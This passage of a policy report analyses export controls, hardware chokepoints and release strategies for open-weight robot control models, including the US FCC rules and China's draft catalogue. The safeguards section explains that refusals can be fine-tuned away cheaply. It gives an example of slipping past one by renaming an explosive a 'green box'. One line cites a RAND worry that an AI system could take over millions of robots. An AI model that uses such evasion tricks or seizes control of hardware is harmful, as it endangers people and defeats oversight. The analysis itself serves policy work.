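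It is uncertain whether China will use these powers against open models. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for both open source and "controllability". Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has not yet decided how to balance the two.

### Posting weights from the European Union

The wording of EU law fits a public download better. The EU's dual-use regulation defines export to include making software or technology available in electronic form to people outside the Union, which a developer does by posting weights. But the EU list also contains the public-domain exclusion, and it has no entry for general robot control models.

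Weights are not yet public when their developer first uploads them, so a government could argue that the first upload is an export and that the exclusion covers only later copies.

In 2012, the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he sent the American journal *Science* a paper on making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. He applied under protest and received the licence. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed it, and rejected claims that the work was exempt because it was basic research or already public. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds. The case is therefore a weak precedent, but it shows that a European government has used export law to control a first publication.

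The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, test the models and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The main training run of GR00T N1 used about 1/140 of that, so a dedicated robot control model would usually fall outside these rules.

### Control before and after first publication

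Until a developer publishes a model, it usually holds the only copies and is subject to the laws of a known country. That country's government can order it to delay release, test the model or restrict who gets it. A state's control over open weights is strongest at this stage, and in some ways stronger than its control over machine tools, because officials need to watch only one developer instead of every later buyer.

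American law would probably need a new rule to treat publishing model weights as an export. The special encryption provision defines posting as an export, but the general definition doesn't explicitly include it, so a developer could argue that ordinary posting isn't one. The Commerce Department could create such a rule by adding an entry for unpublished weights and a clause like the one for files used to make guns.

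The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also requires officials to consider three factors before they control a new technology: how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect its development in the US, and how well the control would limit its spread abroad (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). Cremean concludes that many controls on AI software would be ineffective. The Chinese models count against restricting today's robot control models on the first and last factors.

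Just Security favors reviewing each model's risks before release, then publishing low-risk models openly and limiting access to dangerous ones to vetted researchers. Unlike an export control, this would also reduce misuse inside the developer's own country. But restricted weights can leak quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum.

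After publication, the options for control are much narrower. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once the weights are public, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Existing rules suggest a few. The developer may have an unpublished, improved version, or may offer to adapt the public model for a particular foreign customer. Both would involve a private transfer, and the second would also involve a named buyer whom officials could check. The robots and the computers inside them also still have to cross a border as goods.

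A state could also order hosting sites to remove the file. This would inconvenience casual users, but a determined user needs only one surviving copy, which a site in another country could keep offering.

When a developer releases a model's weights and paper together, as Robbyant did, an official who learns of the model from the paper is too late to act. A government would therefore have to know about such a model before its developer announced it.

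## Controlling robots, joints and onboard computers instead

A state that can't stop model weights from spreading could try to license the robots and computers that run them, since customs officers can still inspect hardware. This would work only if the fourth premise holds, which is that capable robots depend on parts that few companies make and that a refused buyer can't easily replace.

### What a robot needs besides a model

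Joints account for most of a humanoid's hardware cost. Each joint contains an actuator, which usually combines an electric motor with a reduction gear that makes the motor's fast, weak rotation slower and stronger. Tesla's Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. The study puts the cost of parts for one humanoid at roughly $30,000 to $150,000.

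| Part | Share of parts cost | Makers | Ease of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joints | 40–60%, including gears and screws | Mostly the robot makers, using bought-in components | Motors are easy to replace, complete high-performance joints are not |
| Reduction gears | Part of the joints | Harmonic Drive, Nabtesco, Leaderdrive | Hard, though other gear types can sometimes do the job |
| Roller screws | Part of the joints | SKF and a few Asian firms | Hard |
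| Hands | Usually included in joints and sensors | No dominant supplier | A simple gripper is enough for many tasks |
| Sensors | 10–20% | Many for cameras, few for force sensors | Cameras are easy, force sensors hard |
| Computer and controls | 10–15% | Mostly Nvidia for the AI computer | Easy if the computer can stand beside the robot |
| Battery | 5–10% | CATL, LG, Panasonic, Samsung | Easy |

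The gears and screws come closest to meeting the premise. Strain-wave gears fit a large speed reduction into a small space by flexing a thin steel ring, and making them requires special tooling and measuring equipment. Even fewer companies make planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a strong straight push.

McKinsey's warnings about shortages concern companies that hope to build robots in very large numbers by 2035. Suppliers have not expanded because orders are still small. A buyer who wants a few dozen robots can get the parts today. The demand that would cause a shortage would also attract new suppliers.

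Supply is most concentrated further upstream. Powerful joints need rare-earth magnets, and China has about 90% of the world's capacity for processing and refining rare earths. China could use this capacity against foreign robot makers, but it gives Western governments no leverage.

Sensors vary more. Six-axis force sensors, which measure pushes and twists at the wrist, come from a few specialists such as ATI and OnRobot, and each sensor needs careful calibration. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, is already a mass-market product. According to Revelli, the Chinese maker RoboSense supplied robotics firms with 185,500 units in the first three months of 2026.

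The US has more influence over the onboard computer than over the other parts. MERICS (2026), a German research institute that studies China, found that Chinese humanoid makers depend on Nvidia's chips and software but are quickly developing domestic replacements. A ban on Nvidia's Jetson computers could therefore hurt them for a time. It would do much less to stop someone with a robot arm bolted to a table, because an ordinary desktop computer with a gaming graphics card can run most of the open models described earlier. To restrict those users, officials would have to require licenses for gaming cards too.

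Robots also need repairs, since gears wear out and cables break. A large humanoid with custom joints may depend on its maker for years, but the owner of several identical cheap arms can keep a few extra for parts.

### What it costs to avoid Chinese parts

According to a widely repeated estimate, the actuators for one humanoid robot cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 from elsewhere. Modern Robotics cites these 2025 figures from the news site Ars Technica, which attributes them to the investment bank Morgan Stanley.

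A second estimate attributed to the bank fits the first. The investment newsletter *Humanoid Buy #2* (Trader Joe, 2026) quotes total parts costs of about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and nearly $130,000 without them. Actuators would then make up 48% and 45% of the totals, both within McKinsey's range. The match makes a copying error unlikely, but it can't confirm the prices, because both estimates apparently come from the same bank.

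The figures probably describe a large humanoid with complex hands. Unitree's average selling price had fallen to about $25,000 by May 2026, with a gross margin of roughly 60%, according to CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026). At that margin, each robot costs about $10,000 to make, less than half the estimate for Chinese actuators alone.

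If the estimates are roughly right, a buyer cut off from Chinese actuators would pay about $36,000 more per humanoid. That would matter to a company trying to sell robots cheaply, but much less to a weapons programme that needed only ten.

### China's share of humanoid production

Morgan Stanley estimates that China makes about nine in ten of the world's humanoid robots, out of a total of 13,000 to 16,000 (Sun, 2026, *Nine out of Every Ten Humanoid Robots Worldwide*). SVRC (2026), a robotics organisation that promotes cooperation with Chinese companies, puts China's share of 2025 shipments at roughly 80% in one place and nearly 90% in another.

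The counts for individual companies are also uncertain. The research firm Omdia credits AgiBot of Shanghai with 5,168 humanoids in 2025, or 39% of the world total, and ranks Unitree second. Unitree says it shipped 5,500, which would put it first. Whichever counts are right, no coalition without China could keep humanoids from a determined buyer.

Japan and Germany have long been the leading suppliers of industrial robot arms, so a coalition like the one that restricted machine tools might once have controlled them. But FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, told the US Commerce Department that Chinese robot arms now offer American factories a cheaper alternative. A buyer refused by the coalition could turn to the same Chinese suppliers.

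China could restrict exports on its own, but its November notice excludes most humanoids from the machine entry and covers joints only if they are powerful and designed for the listed robots.

### The American import restrictions

The US also restricted robots in 2026, but it targeted imports rather than exports. On 28 July, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise most electronic devices before they go on sale there, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List. Equipment on this list can't get a new authorisation, so new models can't enter the American market.

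The law firm Han Kun sets out the definition in *准入式贸易管控* (2026). A device counts if it meets all of these conditions:

- It can travel, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It works at some distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands or sensor data.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (about 2 kg), including any docking station.
- It has sensors that perceive its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for navigation, perception, data collection or remote control.

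The definition expressly counts AI model weights as software, while China's notice does not specify whether they are included. But the weights matter here only as one feature of a robot, and the FCC does not restrict the weights themselves.

The rule covers humanoids, robot dogs and warehouse robots, and could cover connected robot vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. It exempts fixed industrial arms, medical devices, rail vehicles, underwater robots and connected cars. Drones have their own entry on the list. An exempt industrial arm would probably need an authorisation it couldn't get if it were mounted on a self-driving base.

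"Foreign-produced" has an unusually broad meaning. To count as American, a robot must generally be made in a US factory, and more than 65% of the cost of its parts must come from the US, rising to 75% in 2029. If actuators account for 40–60% of the parts cost, a robot assembled in Texas with imported actuators would fail this test. Procurement law waives the cost test for ordinary commercial products, but Han Kun considers it unclear whether that waiver applies here.

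The FCC rule still allows some sales of foreign robots. The FCC says in its fact sheet that stores can still import and sell models it authorised earlier, people can keep using robots they own, and the rule does not affect federal purchases. The Department of War can also approve a foreign robot. Applicants must disclose their owners and suppliers and present a plan to manufacture in the US, so the procedure is partly a way to attract factories.

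### Software updates for listed robots

Under the FCC's general rules, adding a device to the Covered List also blocks its maker from updating models already on sale. The agency suspended this block for robots on the day it listed them. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows, until at least 1 January 2029, software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security patches and changes that keep a robot working with new operating systems.

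The waiver does not cover hardware. If a maker changes a physical component that contains logic, the robot becomes a new model and loses its exemption, according to the testing company Nemko. It is less clear whether a maker could send an old robot a new control model that teaches it new skills, because this does more than keep the robot working. The waiver is also written for the company that holds the authorisation, and does not mention owners who install an open model themselves.

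The FCC had learned from earlier listings, after which it had to grant similar relief for drones in January and routers in March. Blocking updates would have left Americans with devices whose known security flaws nobody could fix. The agency extended both forms of relief in May. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, counted the May notice as the agency's third retreat from the practical effects of its own rules.

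### The October proclamation

On 28 October, President Trump signed a proclamation on imports of robots and industrial machinery. It uses Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports for national security reasons. The proclamation sets no tariffs for now, according to Stan (2026) in *Robot imports 'threaten to impair the national security', Trump says*. Officials must negotiate with trading partners and update the president within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, he could impose tariffs, quotas or fees.

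The proclamation includes the industrial arms that the FCC exempts. The investigation behind it also covered machine tools, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*. The US therefore already treats robots and machine tools as one security problem, but that problem is US dependence on imports.

蕃新聞 reported that Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the components company Novanta, told the trade press he worried most about the lack of American sensors, actuators and precision gears. An American export control on robots would need to cover these, among other parts, but a country that can't make enough of them for its own factories has little to withhold from others.

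Neither American measure would stop a foreign workshop from buying a robot. The FCC wants to keep foreign governments from spying through robots in the US or taking control of them, and the proclamation is meant to rebuild American production. The measures might make robots slightly easier to get elsewhere, since Han Kun advises Chinese makers to put more effort into other foreign markets.

### Location locks and activation keys

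Relocation detection disables a machine tool when someone moves it, which works because machine tools normally stay in place. A fixed robot arm could use the same device, but a walking robot would be disabled by its own normal movement. It would need to check its position against an approved area, but satellite positioning is unreliable indoors.

Either kind of lock would deter thieves and casual resellers, but a skilled owner could defeat it by replacing the electronics that enforce it. This is probably easier with robots than with machine tools. Most humanoid makers use off-the-shelf computers and motor controllers, according to McKinsey, whereas only a few companies make good CNC controllers. Custom joints with built-in electronics would be harder to replace.

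An activation key is a code from the maker that a robot needs before it will start. If the key expired every few months, the maker could refuse to renew it for a customer who had resold the robot. The main ways around this are to buy through a front company that can get a valid key, or to choose a maker that doesn't use keys.

A stricter version would let the robot run only models that its maker had approved. The robot would check each model file for a digital signature and refuse to load any file without a valid one. A downloaded open-weight model would be useless on that robot unless the maker approved it. But many laboratories and factories buy robots to run their own models, so if only one maker adopted this check, it would lose those customers to competitors. A government could require all domestic makers to adopt it, but could not require the same of foreign makers.

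### End-user checks and withdrawal of service

A maker of large humanoids could check its customers much as a machine-tool maker does, because the robots are expensive, the market is small, and a foreign order for fifty of them would stand out. These checks would stop a sanctioned weapons factory from ordering in its own name, but not from using a civilian company as a front. They would also be hard to apply to robot arms that sell online for a few thousand dollars, because each check could cost more than the seller's profit on the sale.

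False papers are another problem. Odyssey Robot, a company registered in Delaware, told the FCC that it had developed its drone in California and that a Texas company had assembled it. Han Kun reports that the Texas company denied having any business with Odyssey, and test reports in the application showed that the drone had been tested in China. The FCC's own review missed the problem, and an outsider exposed it, as in the Toshiba case. After a security researcher publicly accused the company, the FCC investigated and in July 2026 made a preliminary finding that the drone was foreign.

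Withdrawing service is most effective when the robot depends on its maker's cloud, as with the hosted models described earlier. If the robot doesn't need the cloud, the maker can still stop sending updates, spare parts and engineers, so the robot becomes less reliable over time. Russian arms factories kept some Western machine tools running by finding parts elsewhere, and robot owners could do the same.

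Open models weaken this form of control because an owner who can replace the maker's model with a downloaded one needs the maker only for hardware. The FCC's waivers also show that cutting off a whole class of devices creates political pressure to restore service, although a maker that cuts off one dishonest customer would face much less pressure.

### Limiting combinations of abilities

A government could also restrict what civilian robots can physically do. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) see the greatest danger in robots that combine high mobility, skilled hands and powerful onboard computers. They suggest making robots more specialised and banning the riskiest combinations.

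Their main worry is that an enemy, or an AI system itself, could take over millions of robots that belong to other people. A limit on combinations suits that threat because the owners are honest and have no reason to remove it. It would do less against a buyer with harmful plans, who could mount an arm on a wheeled base and add a computer.

Even for hijacking, Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, complete "no regrets" options, meaning limits that would reduce the danger without harming the economy. The limits would restrict the same abilities that make a robot useful in a warehouse or a home.

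### Cheap arms and open designs

Many useful robots would probably fall below any practical limit. SVRC counts 14 companies worldwide that make arms costing less than $10,000. Eight of them are Chinese, so a buyer could still choose from six others if China stopped exporting.

The SO-101 is an openly published design for a small arm that hobbyists build from 3D-printed parts and inexpensive motors for a few hundred dollars at most. The arm is weak and imprecise, but the SmolVLA paper reports tests of its model on arms of this family. Some open robot control models can therefore already run on hardware that no exporter has to ship as a complete robot.

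A control could cover these arms only if it also covered their motors, which go into toys, school kits and camera mounts. The FCC's 2 kg limit shows that a government can set a very low threshold for its own market, where makers already have to apply for authorisation. An export control with a similar threshold would require a licence application for almost every small robot shipped abroad.

### A workshop that wants twenty arms

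Suppose a workshop wants twenty robot arms to load machines and assemble small parts, and that open models have become good enough for the work. It buys 24 arms, including four spares, at $10,000 each, the top of SVRC's cheap category. Each arm in use also needs a desktop computer with a gaming graphics card, at an assumed $3,000, and a gripper and cameras, at $1,000.

The workshop teaches the arms five tasks. An operator spends 40 hours demonstrating each one, at $30 an hour. The model is free, and fine-tuning it costs $72 per task, the figure given earlier for Cosmos Policy.

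Without hardware controls, the total is about $326,000. With them, the workshop could buy its arms through intermediaries or build them. The two smuggling cases use price increases from Russia's experience. One is 72%, the relative rise in Chinese prices for export-controlled goods, and the other is 300%, the premium on CNC machines and components. If the workshop builds the arms, it buys uncontrolled parts that cost as much as a finished arm and spends 100 hours on each arm.

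| Cost in thousands of dollars | No controls | Smuggled, 72% markup | Smuggled, 300% markup | Built in the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 arms | 240 | 413 | 960 | 312 |
| 20 computers | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Grippers and cameras | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Demonstrations and fine-tuning | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **326** | **499** | **1,046** | **398** |

Building the arms adds about 22% to the total and takes four people 15 weeks. The option to build them also limits what smugglers can charge, because few buyers would pay four times the normal price for an arm they could build for 30% more. Russian factories had no such alternative for five-axis mills, which need large, accurately made structures and precise controllers.

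The home-made arms would probably be less accurate and break down more often. If the work required tight tolerances, the workshop might have to pay the smuggler after all. A control would also cost the workshop more if it had to hide its purchases of motors and gears. But for simple loading and packing, the control would most likely cause a delay of a few months.

### Controls on large numbers of robots

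Hardware controls would be more effective against a country trying to replace workers on a large scale. The earlier estimate was that replacing 100,000 workers would take 80,000 robots, five or six times the current world total of 13,000 to 16,000 humanoids. No country could smuggle or hand-build that many without others noticing, and a shortage of roller screws or strain-wave gears would slow the effort. The constraint is weaker for jobs a fixed arm can do, since the US alone installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025.

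This scarcity may not last. SVRC reports that Unitree and AgiBot are aiming for a combined capacity of more than 75,000 humanoids a year. A control that relied on scarcity would have to begin before that capacity existed, and China would have to impose it.

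## Release choices when other developers also publish

The third premise of the machine-tool comparison is that an item has few suppliers and their governments cooperate. If this is not true of robot control models, withholding one may prevent very little, because people who are refused access can download a competitor's model.

### Foreign availability

Export officials call this problem foreign availability, meaning that a supplier outside the control offers a comparable item. Under US export rules, the foreign item has to be comparable in quality, available to buyers in practice, and plentiful enough to make the American control ineffective.

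Foreign availability weakened the controls on five-axis mills only gradually, because Chinese and Taiwanese makers had to build and deliver each competing machine. While a control lasts, the sellers who obey it lose sales, as Cyril Bath did when CoCom blocked its presses after France had supplied similar ones.

One published file of open weights can supply every user in the world. A control can therefore fail as soon as one developer it doesn't cover publishes a model of similar quality.

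The number of capable developers is therefore very important. Suppose each of $n$ developers has a 20% chance of publishing a certain dangerous model within a year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one publishes is

$$P = 1-(1-0.2)^n$$

If each developer independently has a 20% chance of releasing a model, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three developers and 89% with ten. Real developers watch each other, so one release makes the next more likely. A government could also restrain several developers at once, so the chance of a release depends on cooperation as well as the number of developers.

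### Who publishes and why

The open models described so far come from several kinds of organisation in two rival countries. The reasons in the last column are inferences from what each organisation does or sells.

| Developer | Country | Type | Open models | Likely reason to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | US | Chip maker | GR00T N1.7, Cosmos Policy | Sells the processors that train and run the models |
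| Physical Intelligence | US | Start-up | π0, π0.5 | Research credit, recruits and outside testing |
| OpenVLA team | US | Mainly universities | OpenVLA | Research credit |
| Hugging Face | US | Model-hosting company | SmolVLA | Brings developers to its site |
| Xiaomi | China | Electronics company | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Adoption and reputation |
| Unitree | China | Robot maker | UnifoLM-VLA-0 | Makes its robots more useful |
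| Robbyant | China | Robotics company in Ant Group | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | Adoption and research credit |

Few of these developers depend on selling weights. A laboratory that builds on GR00T will probably buy more NVIDIA hardware, so NVIDIA would lose sales by restricting the model. A start-up whose main product is the model has less reason to give away its best version, which may be why Physical Intelligence has not released π0.7.

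Chinese developers have further reasons to publish their models, although most of the evidence concerns language models. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues write in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Chinese laboratories faced American chip controls and the release of ChatGPT within two months of each other in 2022, and that open models soon became central to their efforts to catch up. Many Chinese developers keep their models open to gain users, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026). The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, adds in *Two Loops* (2026) that the Chinese state supports this approach because it values rapid deployment across the economy.

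The part of the premise that assumes there are few suppliers is therefore already false for today's models. It could still hold for a much better model that only one or two companies know how to train.

### China's talks and the October draft

For a few months in 2026, it looked as if China itself might cut off the supply of open models. The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* summarises a Reuters report from July that the Ministry of Commerce had held a month of meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access. The talks covered closed and open-weight models, including some not yet released.

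Chinese officials also discussed treating the theft or leak of proprietary AI as a national security crime and restricting who could invest in Chinese AI companies. They had not made any decisions, and any limits on overseas access might have applied only to future models. Worry about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for limits, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

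The proposal that followed in October was much milder. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern large AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministries would exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers.

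A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained in published answers to reporters how the rules would treat different ways of reaching foreign users:

| Route abroad | Treatment of a restricted model |
|---|---|
| Releasing it as open source | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| Answering requests through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Installing it on a customer's servers abroad | Needs a licence |
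| Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Running a light version on the user's device | Outside the controls |

A model small enough for a robot's onboard computer might count as a light version on a user's device. If so, a Chinese company could sell it abroad inside a robot without a licence under the catalogue. But neither the spokesperson nor the announcement mentioned robots, so coverage depends on the technical limits in the announcement's annex. The separate notice on legged robots would still apply.

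The draft partly answers whether China's dual-use rules treat the first open-source release of a listed technology as an export. If such a release needs a licence, even an automatic one, the ministry evidently regards it as an export. Officials would then learn of a model before its publication, while they could still stop it.

Companies already have to register before they export listed technologies. On 22 October, an account affiliated with state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). The same account said that AI companies could carry on commercialising "as usual", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*.

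Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is letting the release of open models continue while making clear that it can stop it. That seems right, since Webster still found the government undecided between openness and control in August, and the October draft lets it postpone much of the choice. Foreign developers therefore can't count on China to restrict dangerous models or assume that every Chinese laboratory will always be free to publish.

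### The American dispute over Chinese open models

American politicians have mostly worried about what Chinese models do inside the US. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on Chinese AI models after a seven-month investigation (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They compare the models to Huawei's network equipment. Carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to replace it. The chairmen argue that a model may be harder to remove because companies can alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

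The chairmen also accuse major Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models' abilities. On security, they cite attacks on South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. They also say that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, published a model that could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. The comparison comes from an American competitor, but the US standards institute NIST also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks.

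American companies adopt Chinese models mainly for practical reasons. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used the models for customer assistance, programming and inventory. The committee acknowledges in its findings that no American open model matches the Chinese ones on both price and performance.

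Critics think restrictions would do more harm at home than in China. Just Security's objection, described earlier, is that identity checks would end open access without stopping determined users. Thorbecke points out that start-ups and research institutions around the world now depend on Chinese models. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions in October.

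The United States has so far responded partly by encouraging more publishing. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, but they also want an American alternative. In September, Congress advanced a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)). Two senior House Republicans have urged President Trump to back cheap American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

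Releasing more open American models might make American companies less dependent on China. But it would not stop a sanctioned factory in Russia from downloading a Chinese model, and it would give that factory more American ones too. CoCom's members wanted to keep the same goods from the same buyers, whereas the US and China are competing to supply open models to everyone else.

The two governments may still agree on a few dangerous abilities. China's draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and the House chairmen worry about much the same thing. The Chinese spokesperson also called on countries to work together on the spread of risky AI technology. An agreement on robot control models would need a similarly narrow subject, such as coordinated attacks by groups of robots.

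### The marginal-risk test

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency proposed judging open weights by the risks and benefits they add beyond those of closed models and existing technologies, such as web search. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

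Since then, policy has followed the conclusion more closely than it has carried out the monitoring. The January 2025 rule on closed weights exempted published models, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan that July encouraged developers to release more of them. The June 2026 directive concerned hosted models. No public government programme seems to measure the marginal risk of robot control models.

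When many developers publish, comparing each new model only with those already public can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose a public model succeeds at some dangerous task half the time and each new release adds five percentage points. No release adds much beyond the previous one, yet after eight of them the public can download a model that succeeds 90% of the time. Evaluators could detect this increase by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point, such as the best public model of two years earlier. Governments could use that comparison to see that they need other defences, though it would not show that stopping the latest release would help.

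Developers also have a commercial interest in finding that a rival's model is just as good. A fair comparison should test both models on the same robot and tasks, with the same amount of fine-tuning. It should also cover practical differences, since a model with clear instructions and support for twenty kinds of robot may be much easier to misuse than an equally skilful one that runs on a single laboratory machine.

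### Full publication and safeguards

A developer that publishes everything can prevent misuse only through terms of use and safeguards built into the model. The terms can forbid weapons work, but someone making weapons in secret is unlikely to follow them. The closest machine-tool case is an ordinary mill that needs no export licence under the control lists. The difference is that the mill's exporter must still refuse a buyer known to make missiles.

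Safeguards inside published weights are weak because users can train them away. The House Homeland Security Committee says removing the safeguards from Zhipu's language model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. Removing a refusal from a robot control model should cost less, since these models are much smaller and fine-tuning one of them, Cosmos Policy, for a task costs about $72.

Many users would not need to retrain the model to get around its refusals. A model trained to refuse an order to place an explosive might carry it out if the user called the explosive a green box, because camera images often do not show what an object is for.

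A developer could instead leave certain skills out of the training data. This is harder to undo than a refusal because the user has to teach the model the skill rather than remove a barrier, though a few days of demonstrations may be enough to teach a simple one.

### Delay

A delay prevents misuse by outsiders for as long as the developer keeps its weights secret and no rival publishes an equal. Suppose that open access would add expected harm $h$ per month. If the developer holds the model back for $D$ months and a rival publishes an equal after $T$ months, the harm it prevents is

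$$B = h\times\min(D,T)$$

If a developer waits a year to release a model but a rival publishes a comparable one after five months, the delay gives only five months of protection, though the developer's users wait all twelve. The developer could shorten their wait by promising to review the decision when a comparable model appears. The formula leaves out anything useful that others do during the delay, such as testing the model or preparing controls on robots. Without such work, a delay only postpones the harm.

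Physical Intelligence took about five months to release π0.5, though there is no evidence that it delayed for safety reasons. Governments similarly remove items from machine-tool control lists once they have become common, and China's ministry promises to drop outdated technologies from its catalogue. Delays mostly disadvantage small laboratories and start-ups, because the developer's own engineers can use the model at once.

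### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer publishes a weaker version or part of a system first and watches for misuse before publishing the rest. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes over nine months. For a robot control model, the first stage might support one kind of arm at low speed, and later stages might add other robots and faster movement.

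Releasing a model in stages gives researchers something to test early and limits the damage if the developer has misjudged the risk. It prevents misuse of the withheld abilities until the next stage, or until users add those abilities through fine-tuning. Kongsberg set a partial precedent when it built a simpler controller, the NC2000, for Soviet customers and kept its better product for permitted buyers.

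Misuse is hard to detect because a downloaded model sends no reports to its developer. Months without reported misuse could mean that nobody is misusing the model or that nobody has noticed. A developer should therefore decide in advance what evidence would justify the next stage of release, such as outside tests of how much fine-tuning the model needs to learn a forbidden skill.

### Access for vetted users

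A developer can also give the weights only to people who prove their identity and explain how they plan to use them. This resembles a machine-tool licence with an end-user statement, and it fails in similar ways, through false papers and resale. A leak can spread much further than a resale, though, because an approved user can supply everyone with the model without giving up their own copy, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

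A developer can make slightly different changes to each copy of a model, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the user who received it. This may deter careless or dishonest users, although fine-tuning might erase those changes.

Vetting keeps out anonymous users for as long as nobody leaks the weights, which could be days or years. A leak is likely to take longer if fewer people have them. Vetting also burdens applicants, who have to wait for approval, and especially independent researchers and small companies without a well-known institution to vouch for them. A scheme that accepts only famous universities would be easy to run, but it would exclude many of the people who benefit most from open models.

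### Hosted access

A developer that hosts its model can refuse certain tasks and cut off customers who break the rules, much as a machine-tool maker can withhold an unlock code. This protection ends if outsiders obtain the weights or if users record enough of the model's outputs to train an imitation.

The customer's robot depends on its connection and on the company's willingness to keep providing the service. This may be acceptable in a warehouse with a fast network, but a farm or a collapsed building often has no reliable signal. Images from inside homes and factories also leave the building. Compliance Week wrote that customers' workflows "went dark overnight" when Anthropic suspended its models in June 2026, and it advises companies to have a tested fallback provider. A factory that runs its robots this way would need a second model or human workers who could take over.

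Hosting also does little to protect other countries from the state where the servers are located. That government might order the developer to serve its army or to cut off a foreign customer.

### Encrypted weights on a sold robot

A company can also sell the robot with the model inside but make the weights hard to copy. It encrypts the weights and stores the key in a protected part of the onboard computer. When the robot starts, the computer checks that its software is genuine and decrypts the weights into protected memory. The owner can use the model offline but can't easily read it, alter it or move it to another robot.

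Relocation detection is the nearest machine-tool practice, and here too the file is harder to protect than the machine. An engineer who defeats the lock on one mill may have to repeat the work on the next, but one who extracts the weights from a robot can publish them, and then nobody else needs to break the encryption. The model's protection therefore depends on the least secure robot that carries it.

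Owners can also copy the model's behavior without opening the robot's computer. Twenty robots working eight hours a day would record 3,200 hours of images and movements in 20 days, enough to train another model on the tasks the robots perform, though it would be worse than the original at everything else. Encryption should protect the model from ordinary owners for longer than from a state laboratory with several robots to take apart, but no one has good data on how long.

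Honest owners can no longer fine-tune or fix the model themselves. If the company closes, they may own a working machine that nobody can update. The company could partly remedy this by leaving the key with a trustee, who would release it if the company stopped supporting the robot, but the weights would then effectively become public.

### Publishing methods or data without weights

A developer can publish its paper, training code or data but withhold the trained parameters. Machine-tool makers usually do the reverse, handing over the machine but keeping the drawings. Withholding the parameters stops people who can't train a model themselves, but it only delays a well-funded group until it has repeated the training.

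The computing needed to train a robot control model is affordable. At three dollars per GPU-hour, the main training run would cost about $150,000 for GR00T N1 and less than $65,000 for OpenVLA. The data can cost more. NVIDIA used about 32,000 hours of real recordings for GR00T N1.7, and paying people $30 an hour to produce that much would cost $960,000, not counting robots and failed attempts.

A developer that wants to slow imitation should withhold the data before the code, because publishing a large set of recordings would spare imitators the most expensive part of the work and might even help them train a better model. Releasing only the method lets scientists check the reasoning, but they can't confirm the results without a large budget, and poorer laboratories can't build on them at all.

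### Righetti and Boulanin's proposals

Most work on responsible release concerns language models and biology. In January 2026, Righetti and Boulanin proposed measures for robotics, which they say has little guidance of its own. They point out that the biology preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen submissions for dangerous content, while roboticists face no comparable check before they post a paper or upload code.

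Their roadmap has four parts:

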